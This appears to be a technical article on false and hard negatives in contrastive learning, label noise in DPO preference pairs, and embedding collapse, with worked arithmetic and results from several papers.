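Arora and colleagues call the second case class collision. In a collision, the positive and the negative are both random members of the anchor's class, so the difference between their similarities to the anchor averages zero. The loss is a convex function of that difference, so its average is at least its value at zero, which is 1 for the logistic loss they use. No embedding can therefore bring the total loss below ρ. How far the collision loss rises above its minimum depends on how widely the embedding spreads the members of a class.

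Their guarantee for later classification tasks has the same structure. It bounds the error by the loss on true negatives, plus a multiple of the spread within classes, plus a term that shrinks with more data. With k negatives per anchor and C equally common classes, the multiple is roughly proportional to k/C, so adding negatives can weaken the guarantee. They also construct a case in which training fails. One embedding separates two classes perfectly but puts the members of each class far apart, and another maps every item to the origin. The contrastive loss is lower for the second, even though it cannot distinguish the classes. In their experiments on small images in 100 classes and on sentences from 3,029 Wikipedia articles, extra negatives stopped helping beyond a certain number.

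The model probably understates the damage from collisions in one way. In the model, the best way to lower the loss when collisions occur is to pack each class tightly, which also helps a classifier. But SimCLR's positive is a second view of the same photograph, so it resembles the anchor more than another beagle does, and the network can lower its loss by telling the two beagles apart. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) points out that two such views are still dependent within an observed class, and it accounts for this by making the latent classes finer (a specific type of car, for instance) and letting them overlap slightly. With finer classes, however, many false negatives become true negatives by definition. Whether a second beagle is a false negative depends on whether the later task is to recognise breeds or individual dogs.

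### Why harder negatives are more often false

Suppose that 5% of candidates share the anchor's class, and that a certain high level of similarity is 20 times likelier for them than for the others. Of 10,000 candidates, 500 are in the class and 9,500 are not. If 40% of the first group and 2% of the second reach that level, it contains 200 false negatives and 190 true ones. A random negative is false one time in 20, but a negative this hard is false about half the time. In general, Bayes' rule gives

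odds that a negative is false = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (how many times likelier that similarity is for same-class items)

With the same base rate, a factor of 5 gives 21% false negatives and a factor of 100 gives 84%.

The factor grows as the network improves, so a mining rule that is safe early in training can become unsafe later. *Bayesian Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2024) makes this explicit with a parameter α, roughly the probability that the network scores a same-class item above a different-class one. At the very top of the ranking, the paper's factor is α/(1 − α). If ρ is 0.1, 10% of the negatives there are false for an untrained network with α = 0.5, and 50% are false for a trained one with α = 0.9. The formula is only approximate, since even at α = 1 an independently drawn different-class item would still outscore a same-class item one time in six.

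In search, the base rate of false negatives is tiny, but mining hard negatives can multiply it by an enormous factor. If ten of 21 million passages answer a question, a random passage is almost never a false negative. But a good search engine might rank all ten in its top 20, and about half the unlabelled passages there would then be correct answers. This is why some engineers relabel mined passages before training on them.

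### Subtracting the expected same-class term

Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, correct for false negatives on average, without finding out which ones they are. Call exp(s/τ) a candidate's term, with similarity s and temperature τ as before. InfoNCE adds the positive's term to N times the mean term of its N negatives. Ideally this would be T, the mean over true negatives, but unlabelled candidates give a mixture:

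A = ρS + (1 − ρ)T

A is the mean term over all candidates and S is the mean over items of the anchor's class. Solving for T gives

T = (A − ρS)/(1 − ρ)

The batch gives an estimate of A, and the positive gives an estimate of S because it belongs to the anchor's class. The debiased loss is InfoNCE with this T in place of the plain mean.

If the mean negative term is 5, the positive term is 20 (a similarity of 0.75 at temperature 0.25) and the class prior ρ is 0.1, then T = (5 − 0.1 × 20)/0.9, or about 3.3. With 100 candidates, the terms would add up to 500. Ten candidates would be in the anchor's class and contribute 200, leaving 300 for the other 90, an average of about 3.3 each.

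If a batch contains fewer same-class items than expected, the subtraction can make T negative. Chuang and colleagues therefore keep T at or above exp(−1/τ), the smallest value a term can take.

Surprisingly, the correction pushes false negatives away harder than before. With ten negatives in the example, the denominator falls from 70 to 53, and the total push on the negatives rises from 0.71 to 1.04 (leaving out the factor 1/τ). Each negative keeps its share of the total, so the push on the false ones rises too. The pull on the positive rises by the same amount as the total push, which compensates because the positive represents its whole class.

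After confirming that same-class negatives lower accuracy, Chuang and colleagues tested the debiased loss in four settings. On STL10, a mostly unlabelled set of images, it raised SimCLR's accuracy by up to 4.3 points. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where only about 1% of negatives are false, it raised accuracy from 73.6% to 74.6%. Sentence embeddings improved on four of six tasks. In six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, the debiased loss usually scored higher, but no single value of ρ was best throughout, and results varied a lot between runs.

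### Adding a preference for hard negatives

Robinson and colleagues keep the subtraction and add a preference for hard negatives. They would like to draw each negative from the true negatives with a probability proportional to its term raised to a power b, the concentration parameter. (They write β, which in DPO means something else.) Instead of changing how training draws its batches, they weight the candidates already in the batch:

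A_b = Σ exp((b + 1)s/τ) / Σ exp(bs/τ)

This is the same mean term with more weight on hard candidates. The method weights S the same way, which changes nothing when there is only one positive. It then uses T_b = (A_b − ρS_b)/(1 − ρ). This adds two lines of code and no noticeable computation.

But the subtraction is too small, because it assumes that a fraction ρ of the weighted candidates share the anchor's class, and the weighting favours those candidates. In the running example, suppose every same-class item has a term of 20 and every true negative a term of 3.3. With b = 1, the same-class items make up 40% of the total weight instead of 10%, and A_b is 10. The formula gives (10 − 2)/0.9 = 8.9. Using the 40% share instead gives (10 − 8)/0.6 = 3.3, the true value.

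At b = 0, the loss reduces to the debiased loss, and if ρ is also zero, it is ordinary InfoNCE. As b grows without limit, all the weight falls on the hardest true negative, as if an opponent were choosing negatives to maximize the loss. For this limit, and with infinitely many negatives, Robinson and colleagues prove what the best embedding looks like. It maps each class to a single point on the sphere and arranges the points to maximize

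Σ_c ρ(c) · (squared distance from class c's point to the nearest other class's point)

where ρ(c) is the frequency of class c. This is a version of Tammes's problem, which asks how to pack a fixed number of balls onto a sphere so that they are as large as possible. Two classes go to opposite poles and four equally common ones to the corners of a tetrahedron. A nearest-neighbour classifier then works well even if training only comes close to the optimum. The theorem forbids the opponent to pick same-class items, though, so it describes hard negatives in a world without false ones.

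In practice, moderate values of b helped. With 510 negatives per anchor, accuracy on STL10 was 7.3 points above SimCLR and 3.2 above the debiased loss. The gains on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, were 3.0 and 1.9 points. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a slight gain disappeared as the number of negatives grew. On graphs, such as diagrams of molecules, the method beat its baseline on six of eight datasets and matched it on the other two. On sentences, it equalled or beat the baseline on five of six tasks. Robinson and colleagues switched off the debiasing subtraction for sentences because it caused numerical problems, so those results support hard weighting but don't test debiasing. Training was also much faster. On STL10, the method needed only 60 passes through the data to match SimCLR after 400.

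Raising b improved results on images only up to a point. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to false negatives, because an altered copy of the anchor is a poor sample of its class. When they drew positives from the anchor's true class instead, accuracy rose steadily with b and then levelled off. That test still used the undersized subtraction, so poor positives seem to be the bigger problem. But true positives also give the network better pairs to pull together, which could explain some of the improvement.

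### Unknown priors and uneven classes

Both losses need the class prior ρ, assume that it is the same for every anchor, and treat the positive as a typical member of a discrete class. Liu, Wang and Li show how this can fail by testing the losses on only two classes, where ρ is 0.5. The debiased and hardness-weighted losses did worse than plain SimCLR on all four image datasets. For a pair of classes from CIFAR-100, SimCLR reached 97.5% and the debiased loss only 86.9%. They attribute this to the size of the subtraction, and a simple example supports their explanation. Suppose the second view of the anchor has a term of 20, other photographs of its class have 8, and the other class has 2. The mean over the two classes is 5, and the formula gives (5 − 0.5 × 20)/0.5 = −10 when the answer should be 2.

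Their own loss weights each candidate by its estimated probability of being a true negative. It beat SimCLR by 0.2 to 2.0 points in the two-class tests, but with more classes it was never more than 0.6 points ahead of the hardness-weighted loss. It still requires ρ and needs some labelled data to estimate α.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models*, drop the assumption that all classes are equally common. They work with chest X-rays and their reports, where an enlarged heart is common and some other findings are very rare. They give each anchor its own prior, estimated from the probability that a language model assigns to its report, because they expect common findings to produce predictable text. Their error bound contains the average of |1/(1 − η) − 1/(1 − ρ)|, where η is the assumed prior and ρ is the true one, so mistakes about common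 classes matter most. Assuming 5% contributes 0.28 if the class is really 25% of the data, but only 0.04 if it is 1%. In a test on CIFAR-10 with artificially uneven classes and known frequencies, the correct priors consistently worked better than a single prior for all anchors.

Wang and colleagues also found that the ordinary debiased loss involved a trade-off between broad tasks, such as detecting pneumonia, and fine-grained ones, such as matching an image with the report of a rare condition. As in the beagle problem, a larger ρ means treating more of the data as "the same", and no formula can determine how much of it should be treated that way.

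### Flipped labels in preference pairs

Unlike an unlabelled photograph, a rejected response has been judged worse than the chosen response. Even an excellent answer can be correctly labelled as rejected if the chosen one is better. The counterpart of a false negative is therefore a pair ranked in the wrong order, or a pair ranked at all when the two responses are equally good.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge prefers the worse response with probability σ(−r), where r is the gap in true reward. This probability is 45% for a gap of 0.2, 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Pairs that are hard because of a small quality gap are therefore again mislabelled more often.

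These errors are less harmful than false negatives, however, because DPO already allows for them. It fits the probability that one response beats another, and a 55–45 split in the labels corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With unlimited data, the flipped labels would add no bias. Real datasets usually contain one label per pair, so the model has to infer from similar pairs that the 45% are exceptions, and a model large enough to memorize its training data may fail to do so.

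Label errors beyond the randomness that Bradley–Terry already models, such as those from careless annotators, do cause bias. Suppose that 10% of all labels are flipped at random. A response with a true lead of 3 should win 95% of the time but now wins 86%, so DPO learns a lead of 1.8. A true lead of 0.2 shrinks only to 0.16. Random flips therefore distort easy pairs the most, and no learned lead can exceed 2.2, the log-odds of 90%.

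Pairs with flipped labels also look like hard pairs. Suppose the implicit reward ranks 90% of pairs correctly and 10% of labels are flipped, independently of whether the ranking is correct. The ranking then differs from the label on 9% of pairs because the label is wrong and on another 9% because the ranking is wrong. DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the rejected response has the higher implicit reward, and half of those pairs are mislabelled.

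### The robust DPO loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for random flips in much the same way as the debiased loss corrects for false negatives. Let L be the DPO loss with the true label and L′ the loss with the label reversed. The flip rate ε is below one half and is the same for every pair. The loss on the recorded label, ℓ, and the loss with the recorded label reversed, ℓ′, have the averages

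mean of ℓ = (1 − ε)L + εL′
mean of ℓ′ = (1 − ε)L′ + εL

To eliminate L′, multiply the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtract. This gives the robust DPO loss, whose average over the flips is L:

robust loss = [ (1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′ ] / (1 − 2ε)

The two corrections match closely:

| | Debiased contrastive loss | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated quantity | Mean term of unlabelled candidates | Loss on recorded labels |
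| Rate of contamination | Class prior ρ | Flip rate ε |
| What it subtracts | ρ × the positive's term | ε × the loss with the label reversed |
| Divisor | 1 − ρ | 1 − 2ε |

The divisors differ because only the contrastive method has a clean sample of the contaminant. Its positive certainly belongs to the anchor's class. If L′ were available without noise, the robust loss would be (ℓ − εL′)/(1 − ε), which has the same form as the debiased T. But the reversed labels are as noisy as the recorded ones. At ε = 0.5, the two are indistinguishable, so the robust loss cannot correct for the noise.

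The robust loss has a simpler form. Reversing a label adds the lead u to the DPO loss, so ℓ′ = ℓ + u and

robust loss = ℓ − εu/(1 − 2ε)

This is DPO plus a constant reward for increasing the lead. Every pair's weight rises by ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4. As with the debiased loss, updates get larger for both correct and flipped pairs, and Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that robust DPO learns flipped pairs more aggressively than DPO. It relies on the correct majority to outweigh them. The constant also makes the weights more equal, which reduces DPO's emphasis on the pairs the model gets wrong, where flips are most common.

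A drawback of robust DPO is that a model that can fit every recorded label can lower the robust loss indefinitely by increasing all the leads. Robust DPO lacks the kind of floor that prevents a similar breakdown in the debiased contrastive loss, and its theory instead assumes that the model's parameters stay within bounds.

Conservative DPO, an earlier method, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it: (1 − ε)ℓ + εℓ′. This lowers every pair weight by ε, so training stops raising a lead once it reaches the log-odds of 1 − ε. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, take a third approach and fit the probability of the recorded label, flips included, with the loss −log[ (1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u) ]. With ε = 0.1, the pair weights are:

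| Lead | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Only the last column gives less weight to the pairs that look most wrong. It favours moderately hard pairs, much like FaceNet's semi-hard negatives. The loss of Xu and colleagues does not average to L, which Chowdhury and colleagues count as bias. But it is ordinary maximum likelihood for noisy labels, so with enough data and the right ε, minimizing it gives the same solution as minimizing L.

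Noise also makes data less informative. Robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would with clean labels, according to Chowdhury and colleagues' bound. That is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the robust DPO loss on film reviews, training GPT-2 to write positive ones from 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. These conditions favoured robust DPO because the flips were uniform, their rate was known, and the researchers had removed near-ties beforehand. On a public dataset of real conversations, where the flip rate is unknown, they tried four values and found that 0.1 worked best. With Llama 2 7B, robust DPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 51%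 and DPO by 46%, a much smaller difference between the methods than on the film reviews.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*PORT* (2026) sorts the many later variants by whether they smooth labels, filter out suspicious pairs or reweight them. Dr. DPO, a reweighting method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), uses an extra parameter to control how much each pair counts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead treats the preference probability as uncertain, which is equivalent to adding a penalty to DPO.

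Other successors drop the uniform flip rate, as Wang and colleagues dropped the uniform class prior. Xu and colleagues estimate ε for each pair from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the model and their implicit rewards. A pair with an estimated ε of 0.5 gets no weight, and above that the update reverses direction. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, also allow for ties. They train on the recorded label when a pair's lead is unusually high compared with the running average, and lean towards the reversed label when it is unusually low. In between, they discourage any large lead. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the leads are not informative at first.

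Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO on average, and the next-best method won 55.5%. Its results were uneven, and the smallest model won only 42.5% of comparisons on one benchmark when trained with it. On a standard dataset without added noise, several older corrections did no better than DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, conservative DPO won less than half its comparisons on six of seven benchmarks, and Dr. DPO did so on five.

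*TLRS-DPO* (2026) restricts the penalty on rejected responses to the tokens it scores as risky. When 20% of the labels were flipped, its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark fell by 2.9%, compared with 8.7% for DPO.

A correctly labelled pair that the model misranks is the most useful kind of hard example, but any method that infers flips from the model's own ranking can mistake it for a flipped pair. In the earlier example with 90% accuracy and 10% flips, reversing every label that the model's ranking contradicts would corrupt as many labels as it corrected. Cho and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the losses according to how clear the evidence is, and they report that their method distinguishes flipped pairs from near-ties when they deliberately add both.

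Some authors also use "noisy" for pairs that may be labelled correctly. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for pairs whose two responses have similar probabilities under the model. Correcting for flipped labels would not help with those pairs.

### Biased judges

*Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges* (2026) lists flipped comparisons, near-ties and judge-specific biases as separate kinds of noise. Robust DPO addresses the first and PLC-DPO addresses the first two, but a consistent bias is harder because it creates no inconsistency in the labels that an algorithm could detect. Suppose a judge adds 2 to the reward of the longer response. If the shorter one is better by 1, the judge picks the longer one 73% of the time. The labels then follow Bradley–Terry perfectly, but for a reward that includes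 length. Robust DPO assumes that most labels are right, so on these pairs it pushes the model harder toward the longer, worse response.

Estimating a flip rate for each pair doesn't solve this either. Xu and colleagues' length features are the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths, which stay the same when the responses are swapped. The estimate can therefore reflect that pairs of very unequal length are unreliable, but not that the longer response wins too often. The debiased contrastive loss has a similar limitation. If the altered copies of a photograph always keep its background, the encoder learns to represent the background, and subtracting the average same-class term doesn't change that.

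*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random label flips with flips that depend on length, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and measuring how often the implicit reward ranks a test pair correctly. With 40% random flips, DPO was right on 57.0% of pairs and Dr. DPO on 58.8%. With 40% length-dependent flips, DPO fell to 52.0% and Dr. DPO to 44.9%, which is worse than guessing. Dr. DPO led by 62.1% to 51.7% with 10% length-dependent flips, but was behind from 20% onwards. Perhaps a bias that affects enough pairs becomes a pattern the model can learn, and the correctly labelled exceptions then look like noise. DPO's accuracy rose between 10% and 20%, so each figure is probably uncertain by a few points, but the gap at 40% is larger. To detect such a bias, a developer needs information from outside the dataset, such as a second judge with different biases or a sample of pairs that someone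 has checked for length bias.

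## Why hard negatives can collapse an embedding

Hard negatives can ruin training even when every label is correct. In the worst case, the network learns to give every input the same embedding. Schroff and colleagues ran into this problem when training on faces and switched to semi-hard negatives. Two years later, in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017) trained networks to recognise the same pedestrian in footage from different cameras. They used much harder triplets and got excellent results.

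They filled each batch with several pictures each of a few dozen people. For every picture, they used the least similar positive and the most similar negative in the batch, which they call batch-hard mining. They compared this with random triplets and with offline mining, which searches a large part of the dataset for hard triplets. The scores are mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality, on people held out from training:

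| Triplets | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.2 | Margin 0.5 | Margin 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.8 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| Offline hard | 16.6 (stuck) | 61.4 | 32.0 (stuck) | 41.5 |
| Batch-hard | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 63.8 |

Hermans and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the pool. The hardest triplet among 128 pictures is only moderately hard compared with the hardest in the whole dataset, which is often an outlier or a labelling mistake. But offline mining worked well at a margin of 0.2 and failed at 0.1 and 0.5, so outliers are probably not the whole explanation.

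### Total, dimensional and neural collapse

In total collapse, all embeddings converge to a single point. In dimensional collapse, they stay apart but vary along only a few directions, so most of the embedding's dimensions are wasted. In neural collapse, which is not a failure despite its name, each class converges to its own point and the points are evenly spaced.

The hardest negatives could lead to total collapse because collapse can lower the triplet loss. If the embedding maps every input to the same point, all distances are zero and every triplet's loss equals the margin, which is 0.2 in FaceNet. Suppose instead that an anchor has cosine similarity 0.5 to the positive and 0.95 to the negative. The squared distances are 1.0 and 0.1, so the loss is 1.0 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1. If training uses only triplets like this one, collapsing to a point lowers the loss to 0.2.

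Semi-hard triplets don't have this problem. Their negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, so their loss is below the margin and collapse would raise it.

This arithmetic doesn't explain why training fails to find a better solution, such as an embedding that separates the classes and has zero loss. To find out why, Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020) examined individual gradient steps in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*.

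### A push that fades near the anchor

Xuan and colleagues plot each triplet as a dot on a "triplet diagram". The horizontal axis is s₊, the similarity of anchor and positive, and the vertical axis is s₋, the similarity of anchor and negative. Dots above the diagonal are triplets the network gets wrong, and semi-hard triplets lie just below it. If the embedding collapses totally, every dot lands in the top right corner, where both similarities are 1.

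For their main analysis they use InfoNCE with one negative and a temperature of 1, and they show that a triplet loss with a margin behaves similarly. Let a, p and n be the embeddings of the anchor, positive and negative, all of length one. If gradient descent could move these vectors directly, one step would give

p → p + w·a
n → n − w·a
a → a + w·p − w·n

where w is the learning rate times the negative's softmax weight. The positive moves towards the anchor, the negative moves away from it, and the anchor moves towards the positive and away from the negative.

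The new vectors no longer have length one, so the network rescales them, which undoes part of the step. When n is close to a, subtracting w·a mostly makes n shorter, and rescaling restores its length. Only the part of the step perpendicular to n remains, and it lowers the similarity by about w(1 − s₋²). That is 0.75w at a similarity of 0.5 but only 0.02w at 0.99, so the negatives that most need pushing away hardly move. Differentiating through the rescaling doesn't help, because it removes the same part of the gradient before the step is taken.

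Squared distance has a similar weakness even without rescaling, because its gradient shrinks in proportion to the distance, while the gradient of plain distance always has length one. This fits what Hermans and colleagues noticed in early trials, where squared distance collapsed more easily, though they did not compare the two side by side. Two of their offline runs still got stuck with plain distance and no rescaling, so a shrinking gradient cannot be the only cause.

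### Entanglement and its fix

A real network cannot move three embeddings independently, because it computes them all with the same weights. If the anchor and negative are close together, a weight update that moves the anchor towards the positive is likely to take the negative along. Xuan and colleagues call this entanglement. (Yuan and colleagues use the same word for a related effect in language models.) They model it by adding part of each similarity's change to the other:

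total change in s₊ = Δs₊ + p·q·Δs₋
total change in s₋ = Δs₋ + p·q·Δs₊

Here p is the strength of entanglement, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), not the positive's embedding as before. We define q = s₊·s₋, so the effect is strongest when all three items are close together.

The table applies this to two triplets, assuming a small step and a positive and negative that lie in unrelated directions from the anchor. Changes are in units of w:

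| Triplet | Entanglement | Change in s₊ | Change in s₋ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (s₊ = 0.5, s₋ = 0.95) | None | +1.50 | −0.20 |
| Hard | Complete | +1.41 | +0.52 |
| Semi-hard (s₊ = 0.8, s₋ = 0.7) | None | +0.72 | −1.02 |
| Semi-hard | Complete | +0.15 | −0.62 |

With complete entanglement, the semi-hard triplet still separates, but the hard negative moves towards the anchor, so its triplet moves towards the top right corner. The hard triplet does this whenever p is above about 0.27, because the push on the negative is nearly zero while the pull on the distant positive is strong, and even a modest share of that pull outweighs the push.

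Xuan and colleagues chose the formula for q because it behaves sensibly, rather than deriving it from a network. But when they trained with the hardest negatives and plotted real triplets over the first 12 steps, most moved towards the corner, as the model predicts.

Their fix changes the loss only for triplets that the network gets wrong:

loss = λ·s₋ if s₋ > s₊, and the usual loss otherwise

They set λ to 1. The loss for a hard triplet no longer contains s₊, so it pushes the negative away without pulling the positive in. In the example, s₋ now falls by 0.20 units, even with complete entanglement. The push is still weak because the fix removes the drag on the negative but does not restore the gradient lost to rescaling.

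They compared this loss, trained on the hardest negatives, with ordinary semi-hard training. The scores are the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the right class:

| Dataset | Batch size | Embedding dimension | Semi-hard | Hardest, with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200) | 128 | 64 | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| Cars (CAR196) | 128 | 64 | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| Products (Stanford Online Products) | 512 | 512 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
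| Clothes (In-shop) | 512 | 512 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Hotel rooms (Hotels-50K) | 512 | 256 | 18.8 | 29.2 |

The gain was largest for hotel rooms, where many triplets were still hard late in training. A drawback of semi-hard selection is that it may never select two images of different classes if they start out almost identical in the embedding. Xuan and colleagues suspect that this is why its negatives still looked rather random at the end of training.

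Some of the gain may come from another change in the new loss, which stops forcing very different pictures of one class together. Xuan and colleagues think this reduces memorization. On the cars, the new loss left the training classes more spread out than semi-hard training did, but gave higher similarities within classes the network had never seen. They did not separate the two effects by testing semi-hard negatives with a weaker pull on the positive.

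### Batch size and the nearest solution

In *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem*, Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) point out that entanglement explains why hard mining fails but not why it worked for Hermans and colleagues, and they propose another explanation. They call an embedding triplet-separated if every item is at least as close to all members of its own class as to any item from another class. They prove that the loss on the hardest triplet is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the distance between the current embedding and the nearest triplet-separated one. This distance is roughly the farthest any point would have to move.

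The proof uses the isometric approximation theorem. By this theorem, if two embeddings have nearly the same distances between all pairs of points, one is close to a rotated, shifted or mirrored copy of the other. The hardest triplet measures how far the current distances are from acceptable ones, and the theorem relates this gap to the points' positions.

The nearest triplet-separated embedding may be a tiny one. If a random cloud of points has its classes thoroughly mixed, shrinking the cloud can require less movement than sorting it. Assuming that training ends at a triplet-separated embedding, the conference version by Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) derives the bound

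final diameter ≥ initial diameter − c × initial loss on the hardest triplet

where the diameter is the largest distance between two embeddings and c is a constant. A larger batch contains a worse hardest triplet, which weakens the bound. More embedding dimensions should increase the initial diameter faster than the loss, which strengthens it. The bound only permits collapse when the right side reaches zero, so the prediction that collapse will then happen is a further hypothesis.

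The idea fits the earlier reports. Hermans and colleagues avoided collapse with 128-dimensional embeddings and batches of 72, whereas Schroff and colleagues saw collapse with the same number of dimensions and batches of about 1,800. Xu and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of pedestrians, training three networks for each of 20 combinations of the numbers of people and pictures per batch. With 128 dimensions, the embeddings collapsed when batches were large but not when they were small. With the batch size fixed at 32, embeddings with few dimensions collapsed. Three other datasets showed the same effect of batch size, but only one of them also showed the effect of dimension.

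The main weakness of this evidence is the margin, which was zero in most runs. Without a margin, a completely collapsed embedding has zero loss and counts as triplet-separated. Results were similar at margins of 0.01 and 0.05, with collapse starting at batch sizes of around 128. At 0.1, Xu and colleagues abandoned the runs because the validation loss was rising while the training loss stayed at 0.1. They blamed overfitting, but a collapsed network would also have a loss of exactly 0.1 at that margin. FaceNet used a margin of 0.2 with squared distances, so these experiments don't reproduce its conditions.

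Xuan and colleagues' results fit both explanations. They report that ordinary hard mining collapsed on birds, cars and hotel rooms, and they attribute this to the large share of hard triplets those datasets had at the start of training. But their results table also shows that the batch size was twice the embedding dimension for these three datasets and equal to it for products and clothes.

Perhaps the two explanations describe the same failure, one by its steps and the other by its end state. Both depend on how mixed up the classes are at the start. Hermans and colleagues report something similar from their training logs. The embeddings first contract towards their common centre, then have to "pass" each other to reach their own clusters. Training got stuck before they could do so when the initial spread was too small for the margin. Hermans and colleagues also warn that the loss is a poor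 guide to progress, because mining keeps replacing solved triplets with new hard ones, and recommend monitoring the distances between embeddings instead.

### Hard negatives that prevent collapse

Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning*, found the opposite effect, in which moderately hard negatives prevented dimensional collapse. They start by proving what the best possible embedding looks like. Suppose there are C equally common classes, all negatives come from other classes, and no embedding is longer than one. The similarity of anchor and positive is then at most 1. If μ is the mean embedding of a class, the average similarity between two different class means is

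( ‖Σμ‖² − Σ‖μ‖² ) / ( C(C − 1) )

The average similarity between the means of different classes is lowest, at −1/(C − 1), when the means add up to zero and each has length one. The loss is a convex function of the differences between negative and positive similarities, so its average is at least its value at the average difference. Therefore, no embedding can have a lower loss than one where every positive has similarity 1 and every negative has similarity −1/(C − 1).

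An embedding reaches this limit if it maps each class to a single point and all pairs of points are equally far apart, an arrangement called neural collapse. With three classes, the points form an equilateral triangle. With 100 classes, the similarity between any two points is about −0.01, so their vectors are almost at right angles. This arrangement is the only optimum for InfoNCE, but reaching it with C classes requires at least C − 1 dimensions and a network flexible enough to produce it.

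Favouring hard negatives doesn't change the optimum. Jiang and colleagues prove that favouring them can never lower the loss of a given embedding. At the optimum the classes are evenly spaced, so all negatives are equally hard and favouring the hard ones has no effect. So if hard negatives help, it must be by making the optimum easier to reach.

To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 with 99 dimensions, 256 negatives per anchor and a temperature of 1. They drew negatives with probability proportional to exp(b·s), where b plays the same role as Robinson and colleagues' concentration parameter. The theoretical minimum of the loss is 0.3105, and after 400 passes through the data the networks had reached:

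| b | 0 (random) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.3384 | 0.3603 | 0.3106 | 0.3107 | 0.3222 |

With random negatives, the class means varied orders of magnitude more in some directions than in others. At b = 5 and b = 10, the class means were close to evenly spaced, and test accuracy was more than 40 points higher than with random negatives.

That gain is so large partly because the baseline was weak. At a temperature of 1, InfoNCE hardly distinguishes hard negatives from easy ones. Drawing negatives in proportion to exp(b·s) and then weighting them by exp(s) emphasizes them in proportion to exp((b + 1)s), as ordinary InfoNCE does at a temperature of 1/(b + 1). The two best settings correspond to temperatures of about 0.17 and 0.09. So the experiment shows that some emphasis on hard negatives is needed, but not that mining helps a network that already trains at a low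 temperature.

The starting embedding mattered here too. When Jiang and colleagues started from a nearly evenly spaced embedding, training with random negatives kept it that way. The ordinary loss therefore doesn't favour dimensional collapse, but training from random weights fails to escape it. They don't explain why hard negatives help. Perhaps, when two classes overlap, random negatives spread the repulsion over all 99 other classes, while hard negatives concentrate it on the overlapping one.

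When negatives could come from the anchor's own class, making them too hard damaged the embedding. Even when training started from a nearly ideal embedding, the average error in the similarities between classes rose to 0.047 at hardness b = 10 and 0.586 at b = 30, compared with 0.005 for random negatives. Jiang and colleagues suggest that harder sampling picks more false negatives. With SimCLR-style positives, no level of hardness spaced the classes evenly.

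Normalization, which limits the length of the embeddings, was also necessary for the classes to become evenly spaced. Without it, dimensional collapse occurred with both random and hard negatives. But with random negatives, the collapse was milder without normalization than with it, so normalization helped only in combination with hard negatives.

### Reconciling the two results

The even-spacing theorem also covers a triplet loss with unit-length embeddings and a positive margin, so total collapse is not the best solution to that loss. In both lines of work, the network fails before reaching a better one. Hard mining takes each anchor's gradient from one extreme negative, often with a distant positive that pulls hard in the other direction. Jiang and colleagues instead average over 256 negatives, with hard ones more likely to be chosen, and their loss starts to worsen again at b = 30, as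 the preference for hard negatives becomes extreme.

Batch size also had different effects in the two studies. Jiang and colleagues got evenly spaced classes with batches from 64 to 512 but not with 32, probably because a batch that small contains few of the 100 classes. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the embedding collapsed with large batches but not with small ones. Neither group trained with the other's loss, so it isn't clear whether the number of negatives, the strength of the tilt or the form of the loss explains the difference.

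More recently, Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo proved in *Provable Accuracy Collapse of Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* that a different kind of collapse can occur, in which accuracy on triplets drops suddenly because the embedding has too few dimensions for the data. Better mining could not fix this. The result is another reason to be careful when interpreting failures in low dimensions.

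### Which steps depend on the geometry

The weakening of the push between points as they get closer depends on using unit-length vectors or squared distances. With either one, the gradient is zero when all points coincide, so total collapse is a stationary point. DPO has no such stationary point when the two responses in each pair have equal scores. Each pair then has a weight of 0.5, and its gradient separates the two responses unless the gradients of their log-probabilities are identical.

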